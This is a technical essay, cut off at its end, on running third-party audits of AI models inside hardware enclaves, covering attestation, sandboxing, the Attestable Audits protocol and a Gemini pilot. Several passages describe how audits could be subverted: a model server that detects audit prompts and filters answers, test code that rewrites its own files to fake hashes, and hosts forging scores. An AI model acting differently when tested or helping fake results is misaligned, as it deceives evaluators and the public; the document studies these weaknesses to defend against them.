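# Keeping the trusted code small in enclave-based audits of AI models

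## What an enclave proves about an audit, and which code must be trusted

An AI audit is a test of an AI model by someone other than the company that built it. The auditor gives the model questions or tasks, scores the answers and reports a result, such as how often the model helps a user who asks for instructions to make a weapon. The developer usually keeps the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) secret, because anyone with a copy could run the model. Auditors usually don't share their tests with the developer, who could train on them, deliberately or by accident, making later scores too high.

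An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated environment inside a computer. The computer's owner cannot read the enclave's memory, and outsiders can obtain proof of which software it has loaded. This allows a model's owner and an auditor to run an audit without revealing their secrets to each other. The weights and tests enter in encrypted form, the audit runs inside, and only the result comes out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

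The software that runs such an audit, called the audit harness, loads the model, runs the tests, scores the answers and reports the result. It handles both secrets in readable form, so a faulty or malicious harness could leak either one. Proof of which harness is running therefore helps a party only if it has some reason to trust that harness, usually that somebody has read the code. However, auditors constantly rewrite tests and scoring scripts, and few organisations can read every version. One remedy is to split the harness into a small core, which all parties review and which seldom changes, and the evaluation content (the prompts, test code and scoring code), which changes often. The core runs this content inside a sandbox, which restricts the memory, files, network and functions a program can reach.

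### The parties and their fears

The developer mainly fears that its weights will leave the enclave, but it may also fear an unfair score. The auditor fears that its tests will end up in training data, and that the developer will submit a different model from the one it sells. Customers, regulators and other members of the public who rely on the score can't see the weights or the tests, and have to consider that the auditor may have been careless or may have agreed with the developer on a flattering result. The host, usually a cloud company, owns the machine. It wants to show the others that it cannot read their secrets, and to protect its other systems from attack by their code.

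*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, covers a closely related case, in which a model answers confidential user queries. In its threat model, any party may attack the others, and the attacker has complete control of the machine outside the enclave. An audit needs the same assumptions, especially when one company holds two roles, as Google did in the Gemini audit by supplying both the model and the cloud.

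### From a hash to a signed report

An enclave uses encryption to keep its data private. The chip generates a new key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Proving which software the enclave is running takes more steps.

The first step is to measure the enclave's software with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value. Changing a single byte of the file changes the value, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. These values are the enclave's measurements.

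Attestation gives a remote party reason to trust the measurements. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, the chip derives a signing key from it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. On request, the chip signs a report containing the measurements, its firmware versions and any data the enclave adds. The requester supplies a random number to include in the report, which prevents the host from replaying an old report. The enclave also generates a key pair at startup and puts the public key in the report, so that the auditor can encrypt its prompts and the developer can encrypt its weights for that enclave.

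A measurement is an opaque number, so the parties need a reproducible build to connect it with readable source code. In a reproducible build, the same source always produces the same binary, whoever compiles it. Each party, or a rebuilder it trusts, compiles the published source, computes the expected measurement and compares it with the enclave's. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest rebuilder can expose a substituted program by publishing a mismatch. If only one party builds the program, the others cannot rule out that it added something to the binary that is not in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list two alternatives to a reproducible build: tools that compare a binary with its source, and a binary that a third party has built and checked.

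Full reproducibility is hard to achieve. For the Gemini audit, Google published reference values for the enclave's open-source operating system, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because the inputs include private signing keys. The lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, are closed-source everywhere, so every party has to trust the manufacturer for those.

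A party releases its secret only when the signature, the random number and the measurements all check out. Even then, the secret may go to the wrong machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's report while the client encrypted its data to a compromised machine. An auditor that sent prompts over a connection attacked this way would expose them to the attacker, however good the attested software was.

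### Identified code can still be bad code

If every check succeeds, the parties know only which program the enclave loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login service with the firewall off. An administrator could log in and change the code after the chip has signed its report. A program that copies all its data to an outside address would also receive a genuine report. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) makes the same distinction between deployment integrity, meaning that a particular program runs unaltered, and software correctness, meaning that the program does what the parties agreed.

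If somebody later finds a flaw in a reviewed harness, the chip will still sign valid reports for the flawed version, and an attacker may run that version to get at the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise model owners to withdraw a retired enclave's access to the decryption keys. In an audit, both parties would also remove the old version's measurement from the list they accept.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated guarantee, so what it includes depends on the guarantee. Trask and colleagues count the whole software stack: firmware, the operating system's kernel and startup program, the container runtime (which launches packaged applications) and the application itself. That list is right when any layer could leak a secret. A scoring script that marks every refusal as a wrong answer makes the score wrong but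 leaks nothing, so a developer who cares only about protecting the weights can ignore the mistake.

An audit needs four guarantees, and the code that must be trusted differs for each. In the table, the model server is the software that loads the weights and computes the answers. The release rule is the part of the core that decides which results may leave the enclave, in what form and how often. The chip, its firmware and the enclave's operating system must be trusted for every row.

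| Guarantee | What it means | Other code that must work |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Weights and tests stay in the enclave | Core with its release rule; sandbox; model server, unless the core confines it too |
| Binding | The result comes from the named model and the named tests | Core; sandbox; model server |
| Isolation | The tests cannot tamper with the core | Sandbox; the core's interface to it |
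| Validity | The score means what it claims | All of the above, plus the tests and the scoring code |

Secrecy and binding both depend on isolation. Test code that could overwrite the core could send out the weights or report the hash of a different test. Isolation alone does not ensure secrecy, because a confined test could still encode a few bits of the weights in the score it returns. The release rule guards against this, as do the limits some designs place on output size. Validity is the broadest guarantee, and it can fail even when the others hold, for instance when a test of biological knowledge marks wrong answers as correct.

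The operating system is on all four lists, and it is hard to keep small. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX, which isolates selected code within one application, in favour of TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer with its own operating system). Developers can move existing programs into TDX with little change, but the trusted code then includes the operating system, which is usually far larger than any core. To reduce its size, designers remove what an audit does not need, such as remote login and package managers, and start from an empty image to which they add only the required libraries. In most cases, a "small core" is the part that the parties write and read themselves, and it runs on system software that they accept for other reasons.

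### Two hashes

In an undivided harness, test code and core share one image and one measurement, so every new test changes the measurement and every party has to decide again whether to trust the result. The split design hashes the stable part and the changing part separately.

At launch, the chip measures the core and the operating system beneath it, producing a value *m*. The parties have already reviewed and rebuilt the core and recorded the value they expect, so they can check *m* before they send anything. The auditor then sends the encrypted evaluation content. The core decrypts it and computes its hash, *c*, before running any of it. The core then runs the content in the sandbox, applies the release rule to the output and has the chip sign a report. The report contains *m*, and its field for added data holds *c*, the result and the requester's random number, or a hash of all three.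 The core also adds a hash of the weights to bind the result to a model as well as to the tests.

When the auditor replaces a test, *c* changes but *m* does not, so anyone who has already reviewed the core has nothing new to review. The Attestable Audits protocol follows this pattern by using a fixed image to run each audit in a sandbox. The private-AI company Tinfoil uses a similar design commercially, in which the chip attests to a small program and that program attests to everything that comes after it. According to Gloria Z, Tinfoil starts its enclaves with a measured boot program that enforces the requirements of a configuration file, collects attestations from attached graphics processors (separate devices with their own signing keys), and appends its findings to the report that the hardware signs.

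The hash *m* is stronger evidence than *c* because the chip produces *m*, while the core computes *c*, and a faulty core could hash one set of tests and run another. *c* also doesn't show whether the tests are any good. However, two models with the same *c* faced the same tests, and an auditor that publishes a retired test set can use *c* to prove that an old score came from it. The core should mix a random value into the hash, since otherwise anyone with a suspected copy of the tests could check whether it matches.

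Anything that affects the audit but isn't covered by either hash is a gap. In a review of WhatsApp's private AI service cited by Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that unmeasured feature flags, environment variables and startup arguments can all change what a measured program does. Hashes of weights have a similar weakness. If the scheme doesn't specify the order of the numbers, or takes the hash too early in loading, two models that behave differently can have the same hash. An attacker can exploit either gap without breaking the hash function.

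### The reading cost: an illustration

After the Gemini audit, Trask and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck was now human work, namely legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead. The figures below are assumed, not measured, and illustrate how much of the code review a split could remove.

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines of code an hour and the auditor changes 3,000 lines of evaluation content every week. In an undivided harness, each reviewing party needs 15 hours a week to read those changes, or 780 hours a year, roughly two-fifths of one person's working time. Now suppose the harness has a separate core of 10,000 lines. Reading the core once takes 50 hours, and four later changes of 500 lines each add 10 hours, for a total of 60 hours in the first year.

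The ratio of 780 to 60 depends on how much evaluation content changes and on how small and stable the core is. It does not depend on the assumed reading speed, because a slower reader needs proportionally longer for both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give some reason to expect stability, arguing that a well-designed enclave program that only loads and runs models could serve many different models and might rarely need changes. But an audit core also has to run somebody else's test code safely.

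The saving goes to a party that worries about leaks. A developer that trusts the core, the sandbox and the release rule can let the auditor run tests the developer has never seen, which cuts the developer's 780 hours to 60. The host is in much the same position with code that might attack its machines. The auditor worries instead about the developer's model server, which could copy the prompts or return answers that the named model never gave. A sandbox around the tests prevents neither. The auditor gains only if the core also confines the model server, and even then the server could still alter the answers.

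Separating the core from the tests saves no reading time for a party that worries about the score's validity. It still has to read both, which takes 60 + 780 = 840 hours in the first year. The public usually can't read the tests at all because the auditor keeps them secret, and neither can a developer that suspects an unfair test. Both have to rely on the auditor's competence, or on a reviewer whom the auditor allows to read the tests under a promise of secrecy.

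### What a later input can do to measured code

A launch measurement covers the code and data that the enclave loaded, but an input read later can make a program do something it was not written to do. Suppose a program reserves space for ten numbers and copies in its input without checking the length. A longer input overwrites the neighbouring memory. If that memory holds the address of the next instruction, the sender of the input then controls what the enclave does. A report signed afterwards still shows the same launch measurement.

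At the NDSS security symposium in 2026 Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, proposed external-input attestation against such attacks. A small recorder inside the enclave, at a higher privilege level than the application, hashes every input before the application can read it. It keeps a running value

*M*ᵢ = *H*(*M*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*e*ᵢ)),

where *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th input and *H* the hash function, so that the final value depends on every input and on their order. The user performs the same calculation on the inputs it sent and compares the results. If the host has added, dropped or altered anything, the values differ and the user discards the answer. An attacker that takes over the application cannot erase the evidence, because the harmful input entered the record first and the application cannot write to the recorder.

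The version for AMD processors puts about 2,000 lines of code into the TCB. In tests with two small image-recognition networks, it slowed training by 0.44 to 5.89 per cent and inference by 0.53 to 18.30 per cent, with the largest slowdowns for the smallest batches of input. The AMD prototype took 1.51 milliseconds to hash 4 kilobytes, and at that speed 100 gigabytes of weights would take about ten hours. The authors suggest making this faster with parallel or hardware-assisted hashing.

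The more serious obstacle for audits is that the method works only if the verifier knows the inputs. The auditor knows the prompts but not the weights, and the developer knows the weights but not the prompts. They could exchange hashes of their own inputs and recompute the chain from those, which would show that the host had not interfered but would not protect them from each other. Huang and colleagues defend an honest user against a malicious host, whereas a developer also has to consider that the auditor's test code might be an attack. Checking the hash would not reveal this, because hostile code matches its own hash. The two-hash design has the same limitation, because *c* records which tests ran but only the sandbox prevents them from taking over the core.

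### When the hardware fails

Everything so far assumes that the chip keeps its keys secret and reports its state correctly. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 broke that assumption on current server processors. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham used an attack called Battering RAM to extract sensitive data from protected cloud servers. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.fail, an attack that obtained secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that the manufacturer's checks still rated as trusted. With such keys, an attacker could run AI workloads outside any enclave and still pass Nvidia's attestation. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September, describes an attack that can interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors and, on Intel TDX, forge attestation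 reports.

These attacks all need physical access to the machine, but a fourth did not. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software attack, disclosed in April 2026, that let a malicious host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge their reports. AMD has issued firmware updates, and a party can refuse reports from machines that lack them. DDRop, by contrast, has no feasible simple software patch, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

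For an audit, a forged report is worse than a leak. A host that can read protected memory breaks secrecy, but one that can forge reports can run any program and present the measurement of the reviewed core. That breaks binding and validity as well as secrecy, and makes the review of the core useless. Trask and colleagues' guarantees assume that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break them. That assumption is too optimistic for a physical attack of this kind, because the company that owns the building can act alone.

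According to SC Media, Intel and AMD replied that DDRop lies outside their threat models because it requires physical access. That response is reasonable for a customer who rents a server and mainly fears remote intruders and curious administrators. Gloria Z adds that cameras and locked cages deter a rogue employee in an ordinary data centre. The response is much less reasonable when the developer hosts its own audit, because the developer then controls physical access to the machine and gains from a better score. The auditor would do well to insist on a machine in premises that the developer does not control.

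## Attestable Audits: a fixed image that runs each audit in a sandbox

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge set out a complete protocol for audits with a fixed core and changing tests, and tried it on a small model. They assume that the developer will not share its weights, that the auditor shows its tests only to a regulator, and that the software runs on machines owned by a third party that nobody trusts. They want the audit to produce a signed score and also to let users check that the model answering a question is the one the auditor tested.

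### From boot to published result

Before an audit, the auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test data, so the regulator reads the tests on behalf of everyone else.

1. The host starts an enclave from a published, open-source base image, which anyone can rebuild and measure.
2. The enclave generates a key pair and publishes an attestation that contains the image's measurement and the public key.
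3. The developer checks the attestation, uses the public key to share a secret key with the enclave, and sends the weights encrypted under that secret key.
4. The auditor does the same with the test code and test data, under a separate secret key.
5. The enclave decrypts both packages, creates a sandbox and runs the test code against the model.
6. The test code returns a single aggregated result, such as the share of correct answers.
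7. The enclave publishes the result and a second attestation in a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. It then shuts down.

The base image holds the program that carries out these steps. It can also hold the model server, if that code is public. The weights, test code and test data arrive later, partly because they are secret and the image is public, and partly to save memory. The prototype's enclaves have no disk and keep their file system in memory, so running an image can take several times its size in memory. As in the two-hash design, a new test doesn't change the image's measurement, because the tests are not in the image.

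Two further stages surround the audit. In the first, which is optional, an enclave compresses the model by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and signs a statement that the small model came from the large one. The developer can then have the small model audited and sell the large one, but the signature doesn't prove that the two behave alike. In tests outside the enclave, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 scored 56.2 per cent on a multiple-choice benchmark and an 8-bit version scored 57.5 per cent, counting only usable answers. The similar scores are reassuring about average accuracy, but much less so about rare dangerous behaviour.

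In the last stage, a new enclave serves the model to users. It fetches the earlier attestations from the log and shuts down if the developer loads a model with a different hash. With each answer, it signs a statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer could give this statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. If the developer serves the model from ordinary machines instead of enclaves, users have no proof that they are using the audited model.

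### Hashing the inputs first and signing the result

Schnabl and colleagues give the audit stage as 21 lines of pseudocode (Algorithm 2). An enclave built exactly as written there would produce attestations that prove less than Schnabl and colleagues claim. The pseudocode first runs the tests against the model in the sandbox to compute the result. It hashes the model and the tests only after that run, and the hardware then signs those two hashes but not the result.

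The enclave has to hash the test files before running the tests, because the tests are a program and can change those files. Suppose the regulator has approved a hard set of tests, but the auditor has secretly agreed with the developer on a flattering score. The auditor uploads an easy set together with a copy of the hard one. When the easy set finishes, its code overwrites its own files with the hard set, which it can do without escaping the sandbox. If the enclave hashes the files only then, it gets the approved hash and attests that the hard tests ran when they did not.

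The enclave could avoid this trick by hashing a separate copy that the sandbox cannot reach. A program that escaped the sandbox could still alter that copy before the enclave hashed it. Hashing before any untrusted code runs prevents this, provided that the escaped program cannot replace the stored hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a separate design with almost the same name, describes registers on Intel TDX and similar platforms that let software add entries but not remove them. If the enclave records *H*(*T*) there before starting the tests, hostile tests cannot erase it. The input recorder of Huang and colleagues works the same way.

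Early hashing protects only the identity of the inputs. A program that has taken over the core can still make the hardware sign any result. A false result would carry the true hash of the hostile tests, so investigators who later found the attack could trace every score it had affected.

The missing result is the more serious fault, because exploiting it takes no hostile code. The kind of enclave used in the prototype has no network connection, so everything it publishes goes through the host. Under Algorithm 2, the host receives the score and the attestation separately. A developer that controls the host could replace a score of 51 per cent with 91 per cent and publish it beside the genuine attestation. Every signature and hash would still pass verification, and the last stage of the protocol would copy the false score into each statement it signs for users.

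The repair is simple. The enclave computes *H*(*M*) and *H*(*T*), runs the tests, and has the hardware sign

(*H*(*M*), *H*(*T*), *R*, *n*),

where *n* is the random number that shows the attestation is fresh. The authors almost certainly intended something like this. They write that the attestation binds the model and the tests to the result, and that the sandbox stops hostile code from invalidating "previous measurements", which assumes that the enclave has already taken them. They also say that the listings leave out details such as protection against replay.

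Other errors support this reading. Algorithm 2 derives the auditor's secret key from the developer's message. In the compression stage, the listing encrypts the finished weights with a value already sent unencrypted over the network, whereas the text uses the secret key. Anyone who had recorded the traffic could decrypt these weights. The errors are in the paper's pseudocode and may never have reached the prototype's code. Still, they got through peer review in a few short listings, so reviewers of a small core may miss errors too.

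*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025), a related system from an overlapping group, gets both points right. It uses an enclave to prove that a program came from particular source code. A small trusted component records the hash of the source before any of the build instructions run, and it accepts that hash only once. The final attestation covers the base image, the source hash and the hash of the finished program. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. Schnabl and colleagues report no such check, though it could expose faults such as a missing result.

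Builds are also easier to protect than audits. Hugenroth and colleagues let the untrusted build process report the hash of the finished program, because users can hash the program they downloaded and compare. Readers of an audit score have nothing to check it against, and only the attestation connects the score to an actual run.

A correctly signed score can still mislead if it is the best of many. Imamura points out that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, and recommends that whoever relies on the results prescribe the audit in advance. The Cambridge protocol gives some protection, because the auditor has to encrypt its tests again for each new enclave and so knows how many audits it has supplied. The transparency log gives less protection than it seems to, because a host can withhold an attestation from the log.

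### The unspecified sandbox

Schnabl and colleagues rely on the sandbox to keep malicious tests, or malicious code supplied with the model, away from the rest of the enclave. They do not say which sandbox to use or which files and functions it should allow. This is a large omission because the audit's secrecy, binding and isolation all depend on the sandbox.

Hugenroth and colleagues explain that current enclaves separate a whole virtual machine from its host but do not offer a second enclave inside the first, so software has to provide any separation inside the enclave. Their build system uses containerd, a common program for running containers, and gVisor, a stricter sandbox. It took about 14 per cent longer than ordinary builds in its default configuration and up to 68 per cent longer with hardened sandboxes. These figures are for compiling software, and an audit may slow down by a different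 amount, but they show that the choice of sandbox affects speed.

Algorithm 2 also puts the model and the test code in the same sandbox, which protects the core from both but doesn't protect them from each other. Test code that can read the weights could hide pieces of them in the result. Code supplied by the developer could read the tests, or change the model's answers before the scoring script counts them. Two separate sandboxes would be safer, with the core passing only prompts to the model and only answers back to the test code. The core would then need a little more code, which everyone would have to review.

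### What the prototype cost

The prototype was written in Rust and ran on Nitro Enclaves, the enclave service of Amazon's cloud division AWS. It used llama.cpp, an open-source library for running language models, to run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights and was quantised to 4 bits to save memory. The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. XSum asks for a short summary of a document, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and ToxicChat contains user messages that may provoke toxic replies.

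Attestable Audits repeated the tests on three machines without enclaves. One had the same number of processor cores as the enclave machine, one cost the same per hour, and one ran the model at 16-bit precision on an L40S graphics processor (GPU).

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
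| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

In their introduction, Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the costs in their table give a ratio of about 48 ($5.80 to $0.12). The 21.7 figure is the ratio for the plain four-core machine ($2.61 to $0.12).

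Most of the 48-fold difference in cost comes from moving from a GPU to a CPU, which multiplies the cost by about 22. Adding the enclave multiplies it by another 2.2. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10 per cent slower, but it cost twice as much per hour because giving it four cores required renting a machine with eight.

The enclave's speed still limits what an auditor could test on this prototype. The model's summaries had a median length of 38 tokens (word fragments), so writing 500 of them takes roughly three hours in the enclave and a minute and a half on the GPU. If each of 500 tasks instead needed 10,000 tokens, as a task with many steps easily might, running them in the enclave would take a month and cost $290.

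Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with GPU support would reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that now uses such hardware, serving a Llama model of the same size from an enclave that spans an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The month-long run is therefore a limit of the 2025 prototype, and the protocol would work on faster machines.

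The scores mainly show that the harness works. With 500 questions, chance alone can move an accuracy near 50 per cent by about four points in either direction, which covers the differences between the three CPU runs. The toxicity rates are based on even fewer cases, since 2.4 per cent of 500 is twelve replies. For the unquantised model on the GPU, the table gives an accuracy of 58.9 per cent, but the text also mentions 54.6 per cent without a clear explanation. The enclave's smaller model scored about three points lower if 54.6 per cent is the comparable figure, and more than seven points lower if 58.9 per cent is.

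The result depends on the scoring code. With the same model and the same answers, the enclave's MMLU accuracy was 51.4 per cent when the scorer counted unreadable answers as wrong and 57.4 per cent when it left them out. An attestation would cover either number, and only somebody who had read the scoring code could tell which rule produced it. In the other two benchmarks, a language model compares the summaries with the reference texts and a separate classifier decides which replies are toxic, so the validity of those scores depends on two more models.

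Choosing Nitro also means trusting AWS as both the maker of the security hardware and the cloud provider. Attestable Audits suggests running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a reader who trusts any one of them can accept the score. However, each additional enclave also holds the weights and the tests, so a breach of any one enclave leaks both.

### Where to put the model server

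The model server is usually much larger than the rest of the core, and its developers update it often. Schnabl and colleagues allow the server into the base image, where the launch measurement covers it, if its code is public. If the code isn't public, or the parties don't trust it, the server runs in the sandbox.

Several designs take the first approach. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a reference design for confidential inference, the model server runs inside the measured virtual machine. The *Security Model* for the AI company Cohere's encrypted service lists the container images in the enclave among the trusted parts, and Cohere makes them open source so that customers can audit them. Imamura's design, which keeps the weights secret but uses an open-source server, depends on the same choice. The server computes the hash of the weights it has loaded, and a verifier trusts that hash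 only because it has checked the server's code.

The security company Edgeless Systems took the second approach with Continuum, a product for confidential AI services. The company says that outside parties supply and frequently update the inference code, so including it in attestation and reviewing it regularly "would be impractical". Continuum therefore measures a small operating system and runs the model server in a gVisor sandbox on top of it.

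To open a file or send data over a network, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. In an ordinary container, these calls go straight to the machine's kernel, which handles several hundred kinds of them. A flaw in how it handles any of them could let a hostile program take over the machine.

gVisor, which Google developed, intercepts each call before the machine's kernel acts on it. It passes the call to a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, without special privileges. This second kernel keeps its own record of the sandboxed program's files, memory and processes and answers most calls itself. When it needs help from the real kernel, it uses a much smaller set of calls. To escape, hostile code would normally have to break the second kernel first and then find a flaw in the real one within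 that smaller set.

In Continuum, Edgeless Systems also had the sandbox block network traffic. The model server connects to the outside only through a separate program, the encryption proxy, which decrypts each incoming prompt, passes it to the server and encrypts the answer. Apart from the proxy, the server can reach only the GPU. It needs the GPU's driver to work, and a flaw in that driver could offer a way around the sandbox. NVIDIA describes the sandbox as an adapted version of gVisor, so a reviewer would have to read the adaptations as well.

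Edgeless Systems now sells a confidential AI service called Privatemode. In an undated description, the company gives the same reason for running its inference code in the same sandbox. On a page about confidential AI online in June 2026, it told clients that attestation lets them verify exactly which model, runtime and configuration will process a request. That would require measuring the inference code. But the page is about confidential AI in general and doesn't show whether Privatemode now measures the code, confines it, or does both.

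A third arrangement splits the inference server into trusted and untrusted parts. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted loader that decrypts data, sends it to the AI chip and encrypts the output. Most of the server stays outside the trusted part and can change often without endangering secrecy, because it never handles readable data. The loader runs only programs signed by the company's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. Anthropic therefore does some of the reviewing, and an outside auditor would have to trust the company's engineers or read the signed programs itself.

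Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, checked the attestations of a private-inference service from the company Venice and found that they covered neither the serving software nor the model weights. An auditor using such a service would have proof about part of the route to the model but not about the model itself.

### False answers from a confined server

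Continuum and Anthropic's loader protect the user's data. An audit also needs proof that an answer came from the named model, which neither is designed to provide.

In the enclave's ToxicChat run, twelve replies were toxic, a rate of 2.4 per cent. If the developer supplied the model server, they could add a filter that replaces any toxic reply with a polite refusal, and the rate would fall to zero. gVisor would not block the filter, because it opens no forbidden file and sends nothing over the network. The weights and tests would still have the right hashes, and the hardware would sign the result. The server could also ignore the weights and answer from a second, safer model packed into its own files.

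Hashing the server's code together with the weights helps somewhat. Schnabl and colleagues want the attestation to cover both, and their last stage serves a model only if its hash matches the audited one. If the filter is part of the hashed package, users get the filter too, and the score fairly describes what they use. The server would then have to behave differently during an audit than in ordinary service to cheat.

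Algorithm 2 makes it easier than necessary for a dishonest server to detect an audit, because the sandbox contains test code during an audit but not during ordinary service. The core should give the server an identical sandbox in both stages. The prompts can also reveal the audit. In the prototype, every MMLU question ends with the same instruction in capital letters to answer with one letter only, which a server could recognise with a single comparison. The auditor can make its prompts resemble ordinary use, but it cannot be sure that nothing distinguishes them.

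Running the model server in a sandbox means that a party worried only about leaks doesn't have to read its code. But the auditor and the public also depend on the score being correct, so somebody has to read that code wherever the server runs.

The best place for an audit's server is the base image, in an open-source version that all parties have reviewed. The objection that inference code changes too often is weaker here than it was for Continuum, because an audit doesn't need the latest speed improvements as a commercial service does. It can use the same version for months, until a new model requires something that version lacks, and the parties then have to read only the changes.

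The drawback of this solution is that the audit may describe the weights more accurately than the product, because the developer's commercial server may add instructions to the prompt, filter the output or use different sampling settings. The auditor can look for such differences by sending the commercial service prompts that it doesn't mind revealing and comparing the answers with those from the enclave.

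## The Gemini pilot: secret code limited to approved library functions

A developer that treats its inference code as a trade secret will not publish it in a base image, and an auditor may also want to keep its scoring code secret. Trask and colleagues faced this problem in the 2026 evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from Google DeepMind. They let each side hide its secret lines of code from the other, provided those lines call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

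### Two evaluations and an earlier rehearsal

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent safety audits, ran one evaluation. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. They cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit harmful content in Singapore's context.

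Both evaluations used a virtual machine on Google Cloud, with Intel TDX protecting its memory and an NVIDIA H100 running the model. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, received each party's code and data, collected the approvals and started the job. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, on the UK government's website, describes an earlier PySyft project, completed in November 2023, that gave outside researchers access to the recommender systems of online platforms.

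OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The responses need protection too, because a detailed answer usually reveals the question.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined had already rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset, in place of the institute's secret tests.

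| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Tests | Five rows of a public dataset | Unpublished prompts from MLCommons and from Singapore |
| Machine | Microsoft Azure, AMD processor, H100 | Google Cloud, Intel processor, H100 |
| Cloud company's part in the audit | None | Also the model's developer |
| Code review | Both sides read and signed all the code | Some of Google's code stayed secret |

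The rehearsal took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96 per cent of the time writing and approving the computation, although GPT-2's code is public and there was little to read. A company with secrets to protect would not have shown all its code, so the 2026 pilot needed a way to approve hidden code.

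The rehearsal was stronger than the 2026 pilot in one respect, because Microsoft ran the machine, Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, and neither company was auditing or being audited. In the pilot, Google supplied the model, the cloud and the attestation service.

### From launch to shutdown

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps.

1. The developer and the auditor agree to work together. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the auditor its prompts and evaluation code.
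2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. The enclave starts with its firmware, drivers, operating system and a container that holds PySyft. The party that launched it can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation through a PySyft program on its own computer.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock, meaning a fake model or test set with the same format as the real one. The other side then develops its code against the mock.
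5. Each party uploads its real code, with any secret passages redacted for the other side, together with its weights or prompts.
6. Each party receives the other's redacted code and a statement from a tool called syft-restrict that the hidden passages call only approved functions. It then approves the code or refuses it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose in advance. The enclave then shuts down.

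Under this order, both secrets are in the enclave from step 5, before anyone has approved the code, so PySyft has to keep unapproved code from running. The parties could avoid this risk by uploading only the code in step 5 and sending the weights and prompts after step 6.

Trask and colleagues are inconsistent about what left the enclave. Their diagram shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator, but their account of the run says that AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them. The answers therefore seem to have left in full and been graded outside. This meant that Google didn't have to approve any grading code, but also that no attestation covers the grading. AVERI's staff, not the core, also decided what Google would learn. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings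 and some small-scale figures.

### Approving code without reading it

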